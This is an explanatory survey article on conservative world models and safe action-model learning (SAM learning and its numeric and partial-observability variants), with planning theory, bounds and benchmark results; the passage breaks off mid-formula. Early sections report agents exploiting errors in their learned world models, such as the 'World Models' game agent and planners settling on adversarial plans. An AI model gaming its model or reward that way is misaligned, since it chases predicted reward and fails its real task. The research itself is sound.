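# Conservative world models: restricting AI agents to actions whose effects have been observed

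## What it means to permit only observed actions

Conservative world models are a family of AI methods for agents that plan by predicting the results of their actions. These agents usually learn to predict from records of past events. Their predictions tend to be good when they have plenty of relevant records, but without any they are guessing, and a bad guess can look just like a good prediction. Conservative methods forbid actions whose predicted results are guesses, rate those actions lower, or leave the decision to a person. Researchers in automated planning, reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from reward) and AI safety have each developed versions, often under different names.

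For a robot that carries parcels around a hospital, the *state* is the situation at a given moment: the robot's position, its load, its battery charge, and which doors are open. An *action* is something the robot can do next, such as driving to the next junction or calling the lift. After each action, the robot receives a *reward*, a number that scores the result. The hospital might give ten points for a delivered parcel and subtract one for each minute of travel. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in each state. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) describes the agent's goal as a policy that accumulates as much reward as possible over a planning horizon.

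Porters steer the robot by remote control for its first year while a computer logs every run. A *trajectory* is the record of one run as alternating states and actions, beginning and ending with a state. All the trajectories together form the *dataset*. A program can fit to this data a *world model*, a written or learned description of what each action does in each state.

The *support* of the dataset is the set of state-action pairs that it contains or that the porters' way of driving could have produced. A common action can therefore be outside the support in some states. If the robot has called the lift a thousand times but never during a fire alarm, calling it during an alarm is outside the support. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (Pham and Bera, 2026) applies the idea to whole plans, checking whether the data represent both the sequence of actions and the sequence of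 states that the model predicts will follow.

### Why a planner lands on the model's mistakes

A world model that is accurate on average can still mislead a planner, because the planner tends to choose actions whose results the model overestimates. Suppose a hospital robot can reach a ward by any of twenty corridors it has never used, each of which really takes ten minutes. The model's time estimates are right on average, with independent, normally distributed errors whose standard deviation is two minutes. The planner picks the route with the lowest estimate, and the lowest of twenty such estimates is about 6.3 minutes on average. Another corridor to the ward, which the robot has driven hundreds of times, takes nine minutes. The planner rejects it in favor of an unused corridor with a predicted time of 6.3 minutes, and the trip takes ten.

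Statisticians know this as the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, give it an exact form. Write $f(x)$ for the true value of an option and $\hat f(x)$ for its estimate, $x^*$ for the option that is really best and $\hat x$ for the one with the best estimate. Then

$$f(x^*) - f(\hat x) \;\le\; \inf_x \big( [f(x^*) - f(x)] + [f(x) - \hat f(x)] \big) + \sup_x \big( \hat f(x) - f(x) \big).$$

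The left side is what the planner loses by trusting the estimates. On the right, the infimum is small if at least one good option is not underestimated by much, so a great many other underestimates may do no harm. The supremum is the largest overestimate of any option, so one bad overestimate is enough to do damage. In the corridor example, the right side is one minute, which is exactly what the robot loses.

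In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) ran into the problem with a video game in which monsters shoot fireballs across a room. They fitted a world model to 10,000 runs of a random policy and then trained an agent entirely inside the model. In early experiments, the agent found a way of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing and made half-formed fireballs vanish. When the researchers turned the model's randomness almost off, the simulated monsters did not fire, no matter what the agent did. The agent survived 2,086 of a possible 2,100 time steps in the model but 193 in the real game, where a random policy survived 210. More randomness made the model's errors harder to exploit, and at the best setting the agent survived 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the real game.

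Newer models have the same weakness in some settings. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) tested a planner that draws 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, draws new ones like them, and repeats. On a task where a simulated agent must pass through a door between two rooms, the plan succeeded on 56% of problems after 11 rounds of search, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the predicted cost kept falling. Tian and colleagues traced this decline to the position labels in the training data, which recorded only half of each movement. As a result, the model underestimated how far an action carries the agent, and the search settled on plans that exploited the error. In seven of the thirteen combinations of model, task and planner that they tried, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In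 the other six, it failed on 8% or less.

An obvious fix is to keep every action within the range seen in training. On the two-room task, this cut the share of lost problems from 52% to 37%. On a task with a robot arm and a cube, it changed nothing because only 3% of the planned actions had been outside that range. The failing plans combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) explains that nothing holds the planned sequence to the behaviour in the training data, so it pushes the model into states that the data rarely or never contain, and small errors add up from step to step.

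A predictive model can score well on held-out data and still misjudge what a new policy would achieve. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated the assignment of refugees to cities so that no assignment could beat a random one. The usual method, which uses a predictive model to estimate a new policy's effects, still reported employment gains of around 60%. Published estimates for real programmes run from 22% to 75%. The real gains may not be zero, but this method could not have distinguished them from zero. The method fails partly because a bias too small to notice on past decisions can become large on the different decisions that an optimiser selects.

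*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the second does better in the real environment. For environments with finitely many states and actions, and a range of policies that the agent can vary continuously, the paper proves that a model must either rank all the policies correctly, rate them all the same, or reverse at least one pair. The reversal may be trivially small, and the theorem does not imply that a planner will find it. But the upper bound on its size grows with the square of the effective horizon, which is how far ahead the agent plans. If the model's predicted probabilities are off by at most 0.001, the bound permits reversals of about 1% of the maximum total reward at an effective horizon of 10 steps, and about 10% at 100 steps.

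### Heaven or Hell

Letting the robot try the unknown corridors and learn works if it can recover from every mistake. Hutter (2000), in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, gave a short example of what happens when some mistakes are irreversible. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call it the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

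Suppose a new wing of the hospital has two unmarked doors, and no trajectory in the log involves either. One door leads to a lift that earns the robot a point a day for the rest of its working life. The other leads to a staircase that the robot would fall down, after which it would earn nothing. The lift could be on the left or the right, and everything the robot observes before choosing is the same in both cases, so its policy must be the same too. If it always goes left, then over $T$ days it earns $T$ points if the lift is on the left and zero if it is on the right. If it tosses a coin, it expects $T/2$ points in either case, and the shortfall of $T/2$ compared with always choosing the lift grows for as long as the robot is in service. More computing power would not help, because nothing the robot observes before it chooses shows which door leads to the lift.

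A safe third option, such as staying in the old wing, lets an agent avoid the danger of an untried action, but the agent may then miss a large benefit. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that can either act or abstain for a reward of zero. Abstaining teaches it nothing about what acting would have brought. They prove that an agent which always acts in the first round can face an infinite expected loss if situations can be strange enough. They also prove that when every situation is far from familiar, no method can guarantee that the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero.

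So any guarantee needs an extra assumption. Plaut and colleagues sort the assumptions in the literature into recoverable errors, prior knowledge of what is safe, and outside help. A log of past runs is a modest form of prior knowledge, since it shows what has worked but not what would fail.

### Forbid it, mark it down, or ask

The simplest way to handle the twenty untried corridors is to forbid them. The planner excludes every action whose effects are not in the log. *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* (Stern and Juba, 2017) took this approach for settings where a failed plan is unacceptable, and began the line of research on safe action models. Under this rule, the robot always takes the nine-minute corridor, so it never finds out whether another is faster. If builders close the one it knows, it has no plan and stays where it is.

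A milder approach allows the unknown corridors but penalises them for uncertainty. In one version that Buckman and colleagues analyse, the planner subtracts $\alpha u$ from its ordinary estimate of an action's value, where $u$ measures the uncertainty and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of it to count. If the penalty adds four minutes to the travel time, the corridor estimated at 6.3 minutes counts as 10.3 and loses to the familiar one at nine. If it adds only two, the corridor counts as 8.3 and the robot drives into it. The protection therefore depends on how well $u$ measures the uncertainty and how large the penalty is. When the builders arrive, this robot keeps moving by taking the least uncertain of the remaining corridors. That is welcome if the worst outcome is a late parcel, but much less so if the robot could fall down a staircase.

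The robot can instead stop at the junction and call a porter, the *mentor* in this arrangement, who picks the corridor. Plaut and colleagues favour this because the agent can avoid a disastrous action without trying it first. The porter's choice also goes into the log, so the robot doesn't need to ask again in the same place. But someone who knows the building has to be on hand, and Liaw and Plaut doubt that every deployed system can have such a person. The robot must also recognise that the junction is unfamiliar, or it won't call for help.

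### Soundness and completeness

A planning method is *sound* if every plan it returns works in the real world, and *complete* if it finds a plan whenever one exists. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (Aineto and Scala, 2024) defines corresponding properties for a model in terms of its transitions, each of which consists of a state, an action and the state that follows. A sound model permits only transitions that really occur, while a complete model permits all of those and may also permit some that don't.

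Suppose that in every logged lift ride the robot's lower shelf was empty. The lift may have a weight limit, or this may have been chance; the data fit both explanations. The pessimistic model requires the lower shelf to be empty. Every plan made with it works, but it gives a robot with two full shelves no plan for reaching the upper floors, even if the lift would have carried it. The optimistic model allows the ride, so it yields a plan whenever one exists, but it may also yield plans that end in a stuck lift.

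Aineto and Scala point out that a model that permits no actions is trivially sound, and Stern and Juba's planner permits none when it receives no trajectories. A sound model's usefulness depends on how much it still permits, which depends on the data. A single logged ride with a full lower shelf would remove the restriction, but the cautious robot will not make that ride itself, so a porter has to make it.

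Strict soundness assumes that actions have fixed results and that the log records states fully and correctly. Marking down uncertain estimates gives a statistical guarantee instead. Buckman and colleagues show that a planner that takes its estimates at face value needs data informative about every policy to guarantee a near-optimal choice. With the full penalty, it needs only enough data to estimate the value of one good policy accurately. This far weaker requirement explains much of the appeal of pessimism, but the guarantee is of little use to a robot if the porters in its log never drove well.

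### The opposite habit: optimism

Learners that explore often treat unobserved actions in the opposite way. Two common exploration algorithms are R-Max, which treats untried actions optimistically, and epsilon-greedy, which sometimes chooses actions at random. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) notes that neither is designed to avoid dangerous situations.

Optimism makes sense when mistakes do little harm. If the robot overrates a corridor, it drives there, records ten minutes and corrects the estimate, and only one delivery is slow. If it underrates a corridor, it never goes there, and the error can last forever. With a fixed log, overestimates are the greater danger because no new trial will correct them before the robot acts on them. Steier makes a related distinction about *coverage*, which is how well the data include the states and actions that a policy would visit. An exploring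 agent creates its own coverage, while an agent with a fixed dataset has only what the data collectors provided.

One system can combine both attitudes. In *COPlanner*, Wang, Zheng and Sun (2023) built a learner that avoids uncertain regions when it practises inside its world model but seeks out promising uncertain regions when it acts in the real environment, so that new data reduce the model's errors. This improved both learning speed and final performance on a series of simulated control tasks. However, the approach relies on an environment where the learner can recover from its mistakes. Much of reinforcement learning assumes this by studying only environments in which every state can be reached from every other. In such environments "there is no such thing as real danger" (*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, 2020), but a hospital with a staircase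 is not one of them.

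## Learning a planning model that contains only proven actions

Stern and Juba designed their method for agents that must succeed on the first attempt. Their example is a team of microscopic robots that deliver a drug inside a patient's body. If their plan fails, the robots probably cannot work out a new one, and the disease goes untreated. They also cannot experiment, so they can learn only from trajectories of earlier successful runs, which might come from a machine under human control. The method turns these trajectories into a world model, which an ordinary planning program uses to search for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal.

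The world model here is an *action model*, a format that planning researchers have used since the early 1970s. It describes a state as a list of facts, each true or false. A *literal* is a fact or its negation, such as "the truck is at A" or "the truck is not at A". Every action has *preconditions*, which are literals that must hold before the agent can take it, and *effects*, which are literals that it makes true. All other facts stay the same. For example, the agent can load a package onto a truck only if both are in the same place. Afterwards, the package is on the truck and no longer at that place.

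A *grounded* action names particular objects, such as driving truck 1 from A to B, while a *lifted* action is a template with parameters, such as Move(truck, from, to), that covers every truck and every pair of places. The 2017 method learned each grounded action separately, so a model learned from eight blocks could not be used to stack nine. *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (Juba, Le and Stern, 2021) extended the method to lifted actions and named it *safe action model learning*, or SAM learning.

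### The algorithm

SAM learning first cuts the trajectories into *action triplets*, each consisting of a state, an action and the state that followed. For every lifted action in the data, it starts from the most restrictive description possible. The list of preconditions contains every literal that can be built from the action's parameters, including both a fact and its negation, and the list of effects is empty. No state satisfies a fact and its negation together, so at this point the planner cannot use the action at all. The algorithm then goes through the triplets and does two things with each:

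1. It deletes every precondition that did not hold in the state before the action. The action worked without that literal, so the literal cannot be necessary.
2. It adds as an effect every literal that held after the action but not before.

For grounded actions, Stern and Juba write the reasoning as a pair of bounds. If $\mathcal{T}(a)$ is the set of triplets $\langle s, a, s' \rangle$ for action $a$, then

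$$\emptyset \subseteq \mathrm{pre}(a) \subseteq \bigcap_{\mathcal{T}(a)} s, \qquad \bigcup_{\mathcal{T}(a)} (s' \setminus s) \subseteq \mathrm{eff}(a) \subseteq \bigcap_{\mathcal{T}(a)} s'.$$

An action's real preconditions could be some, all or none of the literals that held each time the agent took it. Its real effects include every observed change, and can include only literals that held after every use. The conservative model uses the largest set of preconditions and the smallest set of effects that these bounds allow.

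The deletion step resembles an algorithm the computer scientist Leslie Valiant published in 1984, which learns a list of required conditions by crossing off any that a positive example lacks. Only successes shorten the list. In Aineto and Scala's analysis, records of failed attempts help narrow the optimistic model but never make the pessimistic one more permissive.

### A truck, a package and three trajectories

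Juba and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with a truck, a package and three places, A, B and C. Facts record where the truck is, where the package is, and whether the package is on the truck. The actions are Move, Load and Unload.

In the first trajectory, the truck and the package start at A, and the truck drives to B and then to C without the package. Move begins with four preconditions: the truck is at *from*, it is not at *from*, it is at *to*, and it is not at *to*. Before the first drive the truck is at A and not at B, so the algorithm deletes "not at *from*" and "at *to*". After the drive the truck is at B and no longer at A, so the algorithm adds "at *to*" and "not at *from*" as effects. The rule learned from this one drive applies to any truck and any two places, and the drive from B to C does not change it.

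The package's position does not affect whether the model permits a move, because Move has no parameter for a package. In the grounded method, the position can matter. In Stern and Juba's version of the example, the truck drives from A to B to fetch a package at B, and the resulting model permits this drive only when the package is there. Data from runs with the package elsewhere remove this condition, but the model still contains only drives that appear in the log.

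The second trajectory starts in the same state. The truck loads the package at A and drives to B. Load starts with six preconditions, and three remain after this trajectory: the truck is at the place, the package is at the place, and the package is not on the truck. The planner can now collect packages but cannot deliver them, because no trajectory so far includes unloading one.

In the third trajectory, the truck drives from A to B, loads a package, drives to C and unloads the package. This trajectory supplies the missing action. It also contains the other two, so it would have been enough by itself.

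| Action | Learned preconditions | Learned effects |
|---|---|---|
| Move(truck, from, to) | truck at *from*; truck not at *to* | truck at *to*; truck not at *from* |
| Load(package, truck, place) | truck at *place*; package at *place*; package not on truck | package on truck; package not at *place* |
| Unload(package, truck, place) | truck at *place*; package on truck; package not at *place* | package at *place*; package not on truck |

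The real actions don't have the preconditions that contain "not". Keeping these preconditions in the learned model doesn't rule out any action that would work here, because a truck at one place is never also at another, and a package on the truck is never also on the ground.

### Why the plans work

Both papers define an action model as *safe* if, whenever it permits an action in a state, the action is really applicable there and has exactly the predicted result. The proof that SAM learning produces a safe model is short.

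The algorithm starts by listing every literal as a precondition of the action, so the list includes all the real preconditions. It deletes a literal only after the action has worked without it, so it never deletes a real precondition. Any state that satisfies the learned list therefore also satisfies the real one.

The algorithm adds only observed changes to an action's effects and assumes that nothing but the action changes the world, so every effect on the list is real. But the list may be incomplete. Suppose that driving off also shuts the truck's tailgate, but the tailgate was already shut before every logged drive. The tailgate never closed during a logged drive, so the model lacks this effect. But the algorithm also kept "tailgate shut" as a precondition, because it held before every logged drive. The model therefore permits driving only when the tailgate is already shut, and the missing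 effect changes nothing. The same argument covers every missing effect. If the literal had been false before even one logged use, the action would have made it true, and the algorithm would have added the change to the list.

The first action of a plan therefore works and leads to exactly the state the planner predicted. The second action starts from that state, so it works too, and so on to the goal.

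A model can fit the data and still lack this guarantee. Juba and colleagues point out that a model with the right effects and no preconditions is consistent with every successful trajectory, but its plans may fail at the first step. *Evaluating Planning Model-Learning Algorithms* (Stern, Lamanna and colleagues, 2025) compares four learning programs and reports something like the tailgate problem in a benchmark called Goldminer, where one real effect never appeared as a change in the training data. A program called OffLAM left this effect out of its model, and all of its plans failed. SAM learning kept the corresponding literal as a precondition and solved every test problem.

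### Could a safe model permit more?

Juba and colleagues prove that no safe action model consistent with the trajectories permits more than theirs. The proof makes sense for models whose safety follows from the trajectories alone. Taken literally, the claim cannot be right, because the real action model is also safe and consistent with the trajectories, and it often permits more.

In a cleaner theorem, Aineto and Scala show that the best sound model permits exactly the transitions that every action model fitting the data permits. Among those models, it is the one with the longest list of preconditions and the shortest list of effects.

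A model that contains only proven actions must exclude any action whose effects the log leaves in doubt. If the state description records refrigeration and every truck in the log was unrefrigerated, the learned Load action requires an unrefrigerated truck, because the log also fits a world in which refrigerated trucks cannot take these packages. Even a better algorithm could not remove this condition without outside knowledge about trucks.

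### How many trajectories are enough

No fixed number of trajectories guarantees completeness, since some necessary action may never appear in them. Stern and Juba therefore aim for a model that is complete for most problems, leaving at most a share $\epsilon$ of future solvable problems without a plan. They assume that problems are drawn at random from a fixed but unknown distribution, and that each trajectory is the solution to one of them. The sample of trajectories may be unrepresentative, so the guarantee can fail with a small probability $\delta$. The planner may therefore find no plan for a solvable problem, but any plan it does find will work.

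For grounded actions, the following number of trajectories is sufficient:

$$m \ge \frac{(2 \ln d)\,|A|}{\epsilon}\left(|\mathcal{X}| + \log_2 \frac{2|A|}{\delta}\right).$$

Here $|A|$ is the number of grounded actions, $|\mathcal{X}|$ the number of state variables, and $d$ the largest number of values a variable can take. The truck example has two variables, the truck's position and the package's. The package has four possible positions, including the truck, so $d = 4$. There are 12 grounded actions: six drives, three pickups and three unloadings. Even for this small example, the bound is about 7,260 trajectories when $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are both 5%.

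The bound for lifted actions is

$$m \ge \frac{1}{\epsilon}\left(2 \ln 3 \sum_{F, A} \prod_{t} \mathrm{arity}(A,t)^{\mathrm{arity}(F,t)} + \ln \frac{1}{\delta}\right),$$

where $F$ runs over the kinds of fact, $A$ over the lifted actions and $t$ over the types of object, and the arity is the number of parameters of a given type. The sum counts the ways to fill the slots of each fact with the parameters of each action. "Truck at place" fits Move in two ways, with *from* or with *to*, and fits Load and Unload in one way each, which makes four. "Package on truck" adds one way each for Load and Unload. With this total of six, the bound is 324 trajectories, the number that Juba and colleagues report. They count only two kinds of fact, however, while their own description of Load and Unload also uses "package at place". That adds two more ways, and with eight the bound rises to 412.

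The proof works by counting possible models. A model is bad if it would block more than a share $\epsilon$ of random trajectories. The chance that $m$ trajectories all fit a particular bad model is at most $(1-\epsilon)^m \le e^{-\epsilon m}$. Each of the eight filled-in facts can appear as true, appear as false or be absent in the preconditions, and likewise in the effects, which gives $3^{16}$, or about 43 million, possible models. Even if all 43 million were bad, their chances of fitting 412 trajectories would add up to less than 5%.

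The advantage of lifted actions grows with the number of objects. With twenty places instead of three, the truck world has 420 grounded actions, and the grounded bound rises to about 820,000 trajectories. The lifted bound stays at 412, because Move, Load and Unload have the same parameters as before.

Both bounds assume that future problems resemble past ones. They also depend on who produced the trajectories. If a human operator could solve only some of the problems, Stern and Juba's guarantee covers only problems that this operator could have solved. A planner's failure to find a plan also doesn't prove that none exists. If 90% of problems are solvable and the planner misses 5% of those, it finds no plan for 14.5% of all problems, and almost a third of these are solvable.

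### From hundreds of trajectories to one or two

Juba and colleagues tested SAM learning on twelve domains from the International Planning Competition, a contest for planning programs, including stacking blocks, parking cars and delivering packages. A planner with the real action model solved generated problems, and the researchers fed the resulting triplets to the algorithm one at a time until the learned model was equivalent to the real one. One trajectory was enough in every domain except parking, which needed two. The number of triplets ranged from one, for a sliding-tile puzzle, to 72, for a car park with 14 cars. A delivery domain with up to 3,600 grounded actions needed 24. FAMA, an earlier learner without a safety guarantee, also found the real model every time but never with fewer triplets. On the largest floor-painting problem, FAMA needed 52 triplets and SAM learning needed 16.

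Part of the gap between hundreds of trajectories and one or two arises because the bound holds for every distribution of problems, including those in which a necessary action is rare. If an action occurs in 5% of trajectories, 59 trajectories are needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The bound is also higher because it treats each of the 43 million models as a separate possible error.

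The benchmarks are much easier. One solution usually contains every action, and the actions have few parameters, so a handful of uses is enough to remove the accidental preconditions. SAM learning can also learn from random actions instead of a competent planner's solutions. In an earlier workshop version of the paper, Juba and colleagues tested this in a world with eight blocks, and SAM learning found the real model after six to nine triplets. Aineto and Scala found four standard domains so repetitive that successful demonstrations contained nothing new after the second problem. To make the test harder, they added parameters to the actions, which produced 10 to 30 times as many distinct demonstrations.

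The 2021 experiment also stopped once the learned model matched the real one, which nobody can check when the real model is unknown. The 2025 comparison is closer to ordinary use. Stern and colleagues gave each program ten trajectories in each of 20 domains, with some random actions mixed in, and then tested each on up to ten new problems per domain. None of the plans from SAM learning failed. It solved every problem in 13 domains and 80% or 90% of them in three more. But it solved only 20% in a domain about planetary rovers, 10% in one about lifts, and none in two others, Nomystery and TPP.

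The main cause was preconditions like the one that bars refrigerated trucks. SAM learning has to keep "not refrigerated" as a precondition until it observes a counterexample, and ten trajectories contained too few of them. In TPP, the model permitted an action in only 27% of the states where it would have worked, on average across actions. All four of these domains have an action with at least five parameters, which makes coincidences more likely. OffLAM assumes that actions never require a fact to be false. This is true of all 20 domains, and OffLAM solved every problem in 18 of them, but all its plans failed in the other two.

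Richer descriptions of actions make the shortage of data worse. Jewett, Solow and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration*, tested a later variant of SAM learning for actions whose effects depend on the situation. With 100 logged actions per domain, it solved every problem in a satellite domain, 10% in a city-traffic domain and none in a domain based on the puzzle Nurikabe. Jewett and colleagues attribute the failures to the strict safety requirement, which needs more data than they provided.

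The evidence for soundness is strong, at least in simulated worlds that fit the assumptions. Completeness is much less certain because it depends on how many irrelevant facts happened to stay constant in the log, which is hard to estimate from the bound for any particular domain.

### What the guarantee assumes

Strict soundness always requires actions to have fixed results and records to be accurate. The proof of safety also requires preconditions to be a plain list of literals. Juba and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable for video games and for warehouses with good sensors. Researchers have since relaxed several of them, but the resulting methods usually give a weaker guarantee or need more data.

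One wrong sensor reading can invalidate the guarantee. If a sensor reports the truck at B while it is loading a package at A, the algorithm concludes that a truck can load a package from another location. It then deletes the precondition that the two be in the same place and never restores it. Jewett and colleagues note that methods of this kind discard the correct description after a single noisy observation. They tried the variant of SAM learning on a real robot arm, where about 5% of the data was noisy. In a task with magnetic blocks, the model it learned yielded no plan for any problem.

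The basic algorithm also assumes that an action never uses the same object for two parameters. Suppose the only record of an action Rinse(x, y) has the same cup in both positions, and the cup ends up wet. The action may wet its first object, its second or both. A safe model must forbid rinsing two different cups unless both are already wet. If another run started with the first cup wet and the second dry and left them that way, it would show that the action does not wet its second object, so it must wet its first. An extended version of SAM learning makes such inferences, but the action model it produces for the planner can be exponentially large.

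The hardest assumption to check is that the vocabulary includes every fact that matters. SAM learning can keep a precondition only if it can express it. Suppose the truck can carry only light packages, but the state description does not include weight. If every package in the log was light, the learned Load action permits heavy ones too, and a plan that loads a heavy one fails despite the proof. In the 2025 comparison, OffLAM and another program, NOLAM, had a similar problem in a domain about making sandwiches. They could not represent a precondition that refers to a specific fixed object, and all of their plans failed. SAM learning could represent it and solved every problem.

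Aineto and Scala's algorithm can detect this problem if the data rule out every possible model. This would happen if the truck had taken one package but failed to take another in what looked like the same state. If the log contained only light packages, the algorithm would not detect the problem. For a robot that works from camera images, these guarantees apply only if it can reliably turn the images into facts.

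### Predictable does not mean harmless

In this literature, "safe" means that the model's predictions are correct, not that its actions are harmless. Aineto and Scala call the same property soundness. Suppose the truck's log includes a Crush action, which an operator once used to destroy a damaged package in a press. SAM learning treats Crush like any other action and predicts its result exactly. If the goal is to have no packages left at A, a plan that crushes them all is safe by this definition, while loading a refrigerated truck remains forbidden even though it would do no harm.

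The designers therefore have to exclude harm separately. They can do this through the goal, for instance by requiring every package to arrive intact, or by adding a constraint that rules out certain actions or states. A safe action model makes such constraints more reliable. Because the real states match the predicted ones, a plan that is predicted to break no packages will break none. But this works only for harms that the model's vocabulary covers. For example, a constraint cannot protect somebody standing behind the truck if the vocabulary has no fact for whether anyone is there.

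Some recent systems for robots and software agents check separately whether an action is possible and whether it is allowed. The planner in *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) uses a large pretrained AI model, which may be wrong about the world. A separate program starts an irreversible action only if physical measurements confirm its preconditions, and starts a restricted action only after it has observed that permission was granted. A robot may therefore be forbidden to do something even if it is physically able to do it and the result is fully predictable. *CAPSafe* (2026), a benchmark for agents that act in physical surroundings, scores plans on success, on safety, and on achieving both together.

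Judging harm also introduces errors. When the CAPSafe researchers asked language models to label single actions as safe or unsafe, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 correctly identified 78% of the unsafe ones. GPT-5-mini identified 97%, but it also labeled 16% of the safe ones as unsafe. *SafeCommit* (2026) proposes a rule for software agents that permits an action only if it is safe in every world in a set of plausible worlds. Its guarantee depends on how well this set covers the real possibilities and on a correct "safety map", which determines what counts as safe. More trajectories could improve the set of worlds, but they would not correct a safety map that treats crushing packages as harmless.

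## Numbers, hidden facts and chance in safe action models

Basic SAM learning has strict conditions that rule out common features of a real delivery truck, such as numeric fuel levels, gaps in the log and wheels that sometimes slip. Researchers have mostly relaxed these conditions one at a time, so a method that can handle fuel levels usually still needs a complete log.

### One object in two roles

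Juba and colleagues developed Extended SAM, a version of the algorithm for cases where the log doesn't show which of the two objects an action like Rinse(x, y) makes wet. It replaces such an action with several *proxy actions*, each covering only cases in which the ambiguity doesn't affect the result. One proxy uses the same cup for both x and y and makes it wet. Another uses two different cups but requires both to be wet already, so nothing can change. (The log must also contain a case of rinsing a wet cup, or the model will require dry ones.) When a plan contains a proxy, the agent performs the ordinary Rinse action.

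Every plan still works, but the model is larger, which slows the planner down. An action can be restricted in two ways for each unresolved doubt about it, by using one object for both roles or by requiring the possible effects to be true beforehand. Ten such doubts can therefore produce up to 1,024 proxies for one action.

### Numbers

A truck's log might contain drives that started with 20 and 60 litres of fuel but none with 40. If the algorithm treated every fuel level as a separate fact, it would forbid driving with 40 litres, and no log could cover every possible level.

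*Learning Safe Numeric Action Models* (Mordoch, Juba and Stern, 2023) introduces Numeric SAM, an algorithm that avoids this by assuming that numeric preconditions are linear inequalities. The states that satisfy a set of linear inequalities form a *convex* region, which means that every point on the line between two points in the region is also in it. If driving works with 20 and 60 litres, it must also work with 40. Numeric SAM permits an action anywhere in the *convex hull* of the states where that action has worked, which is the smallest convex region that contains them all.

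Mordoch, Juba and Stern illustrate this with three observations of two variables. For the truck, let $x$ be the number of packages on board and $y$ the number of pallets, and let the action load one more package. The log contains this action in the states $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, so the permitted region is a triangle:

$$x \ge 0, \qquad y \ge 0, \qquad x + y \le 1.$$

The algorithm also assumes that effects are linear, so the new number of packages is $ax + by + c$ for some constants. The log records 1, 2 and 1 packages after the three loadings, so $c = 1$, $a + c = 2$ and $b + c = 1$. Therefore $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, which means the action adds one package, whatever the number of pallets.

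A fourth observation, in which loading worked with eight packages and one pallet on board, extends the region to $(8,1)$, and the model permits loading with four packages and one pallet. It still forbids loading with four packages and no pallet, even though the truck would be lighter, because the algorithm isn't told that the limit is about weight. The data also fit an odd rule, $x \le 1 + 7y$, under which a truck needs a pallet on board before it can take more than two packages. One successful loading at $(8,0)$ would rule this out.

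Acting within the hull is provably safe because every state in it is a weighted average of observed states. A linear inequality that holds in all the observed states also holds for their average, and a linear formula that predicts all the observed results is also right for the average. This proof requires exact arithmetic. Mordoch, Shperberg and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models*, show that with rounding errors, plans are certain to work only if the logged states keep some distance from the real limits and the goal contains no numeric conditions.

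The original algorithm excludes an action until it has enough varied observations of it. With two variables, it needs three states that don't lie on one line. An improved version, N-SAM*, permits the action along whatever line or plane the data cover. After a single observation, it permits the action only at the observed values. In an air-travel domain called Zenotravel, N-SAM* solved 75% of the test problems at a stage when the original solved none.

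The guarantee of completeness no longer holds, because no safe method is guaranteed to learn even a single linear inequality in two variables from a limited number of trajectories. Mordoch, Juba and Stern show this using an older result from learning theory. If all the logged states lie on a circle, for example, every new state on the circle is outside the hull of the earlier ones, and a straight line can separate it from them. That line could be the real limit, so a safe model has to forbid the action in the new state. The problem disappears if each variable is known to have its own upper and lower limits.

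Computing time is another problem, since it grows exponentially with the number of numeric variables that an action involves. The software that Mordoch, Shperberg and colleagues used for the hulls cannot handle more than eight. The algorithm can learn limits that involve products of variables by treating each product as a new variable, but in Zenotravel this turns nine quantities into 54. The researchers had to tell the program which quantities mattered in that domain and one other.

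In the first experiments, Mordoch, Juba and Stern tested Numeric SAM on nine benchmarks with at most about 50 trajectories each. It solved 93% to 100% of the test problems in five of them: farming, air travel, warehouse work and two versions of truck driving. In the other four, it solved 81% (sailing), 80% (counters), 66% (satellites) and 38% (planetary rovers). The rover domain has ten actions and 26 kinds of fact, far more kinds of fact than the other domains.

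The later study compared Numeric SAM with PlanMiner, a numeric learner without a safety guarantee, on ten benchmarks with up to 80 trajectories. None of the plans from Numeric SAM contained an inapplicable action. PlanMiner's model led to inapplicable plans for 75% of farming problems and all sailing problems. In Zenotravel, PlanMiner learned that refuelling adds a full tank of fuel to whatever is already there. But PlanMiner usually solved more problems than Numeric SAM in the warehouse, driving and rover domains. In the warehouse domain, Numeric SAM's model permitted actions in only 36% of the states where they would have worked, while PlanMiner's permitted them in all of those states.

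### Facts missing from the log

If a sensor records the truck's tailgate only some of the time, the algorithm has to learn from incomplete states. *Learning Safe Action Models with Partial Observability* (Le, Juba and Stern, 2024) adapts SAM learning to such logs with a method called PI-SAM. It applies the usual rules to a fact only if the log contains its value just before and just after the action.

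Suppose the log records that the tailgate was open before a drive but not whether it was open afterwards. The drive worked, so a shut tailgate cannot be a real precondition. But the drive may have shut the tailgate. If the algorithm deleted the precondition, the planner might wrongly predict that the tailgate would be open on arrival. PI-SAM therefore keeps "tailgate shut" as a precondition until it finds a drive that began with the tailgate open and has the tailgate's position recorded both before and after.

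Every plan still works, however many readings are missing, but completeness depends on which ones are missing. If the log never contains the tailgate's position, no safe model can permit any action at all, because each action might require the tailgate to be open or to be shut. Le and colleagues therefore assume a minimum chance $\eta$ of seeing the evidence. Whenever an action works without some literal, the log must contain that fact both before and after with probability at least $\eta$. With $|F|$ facts and $|A|$ actions, the sufficient number of trajectories is then

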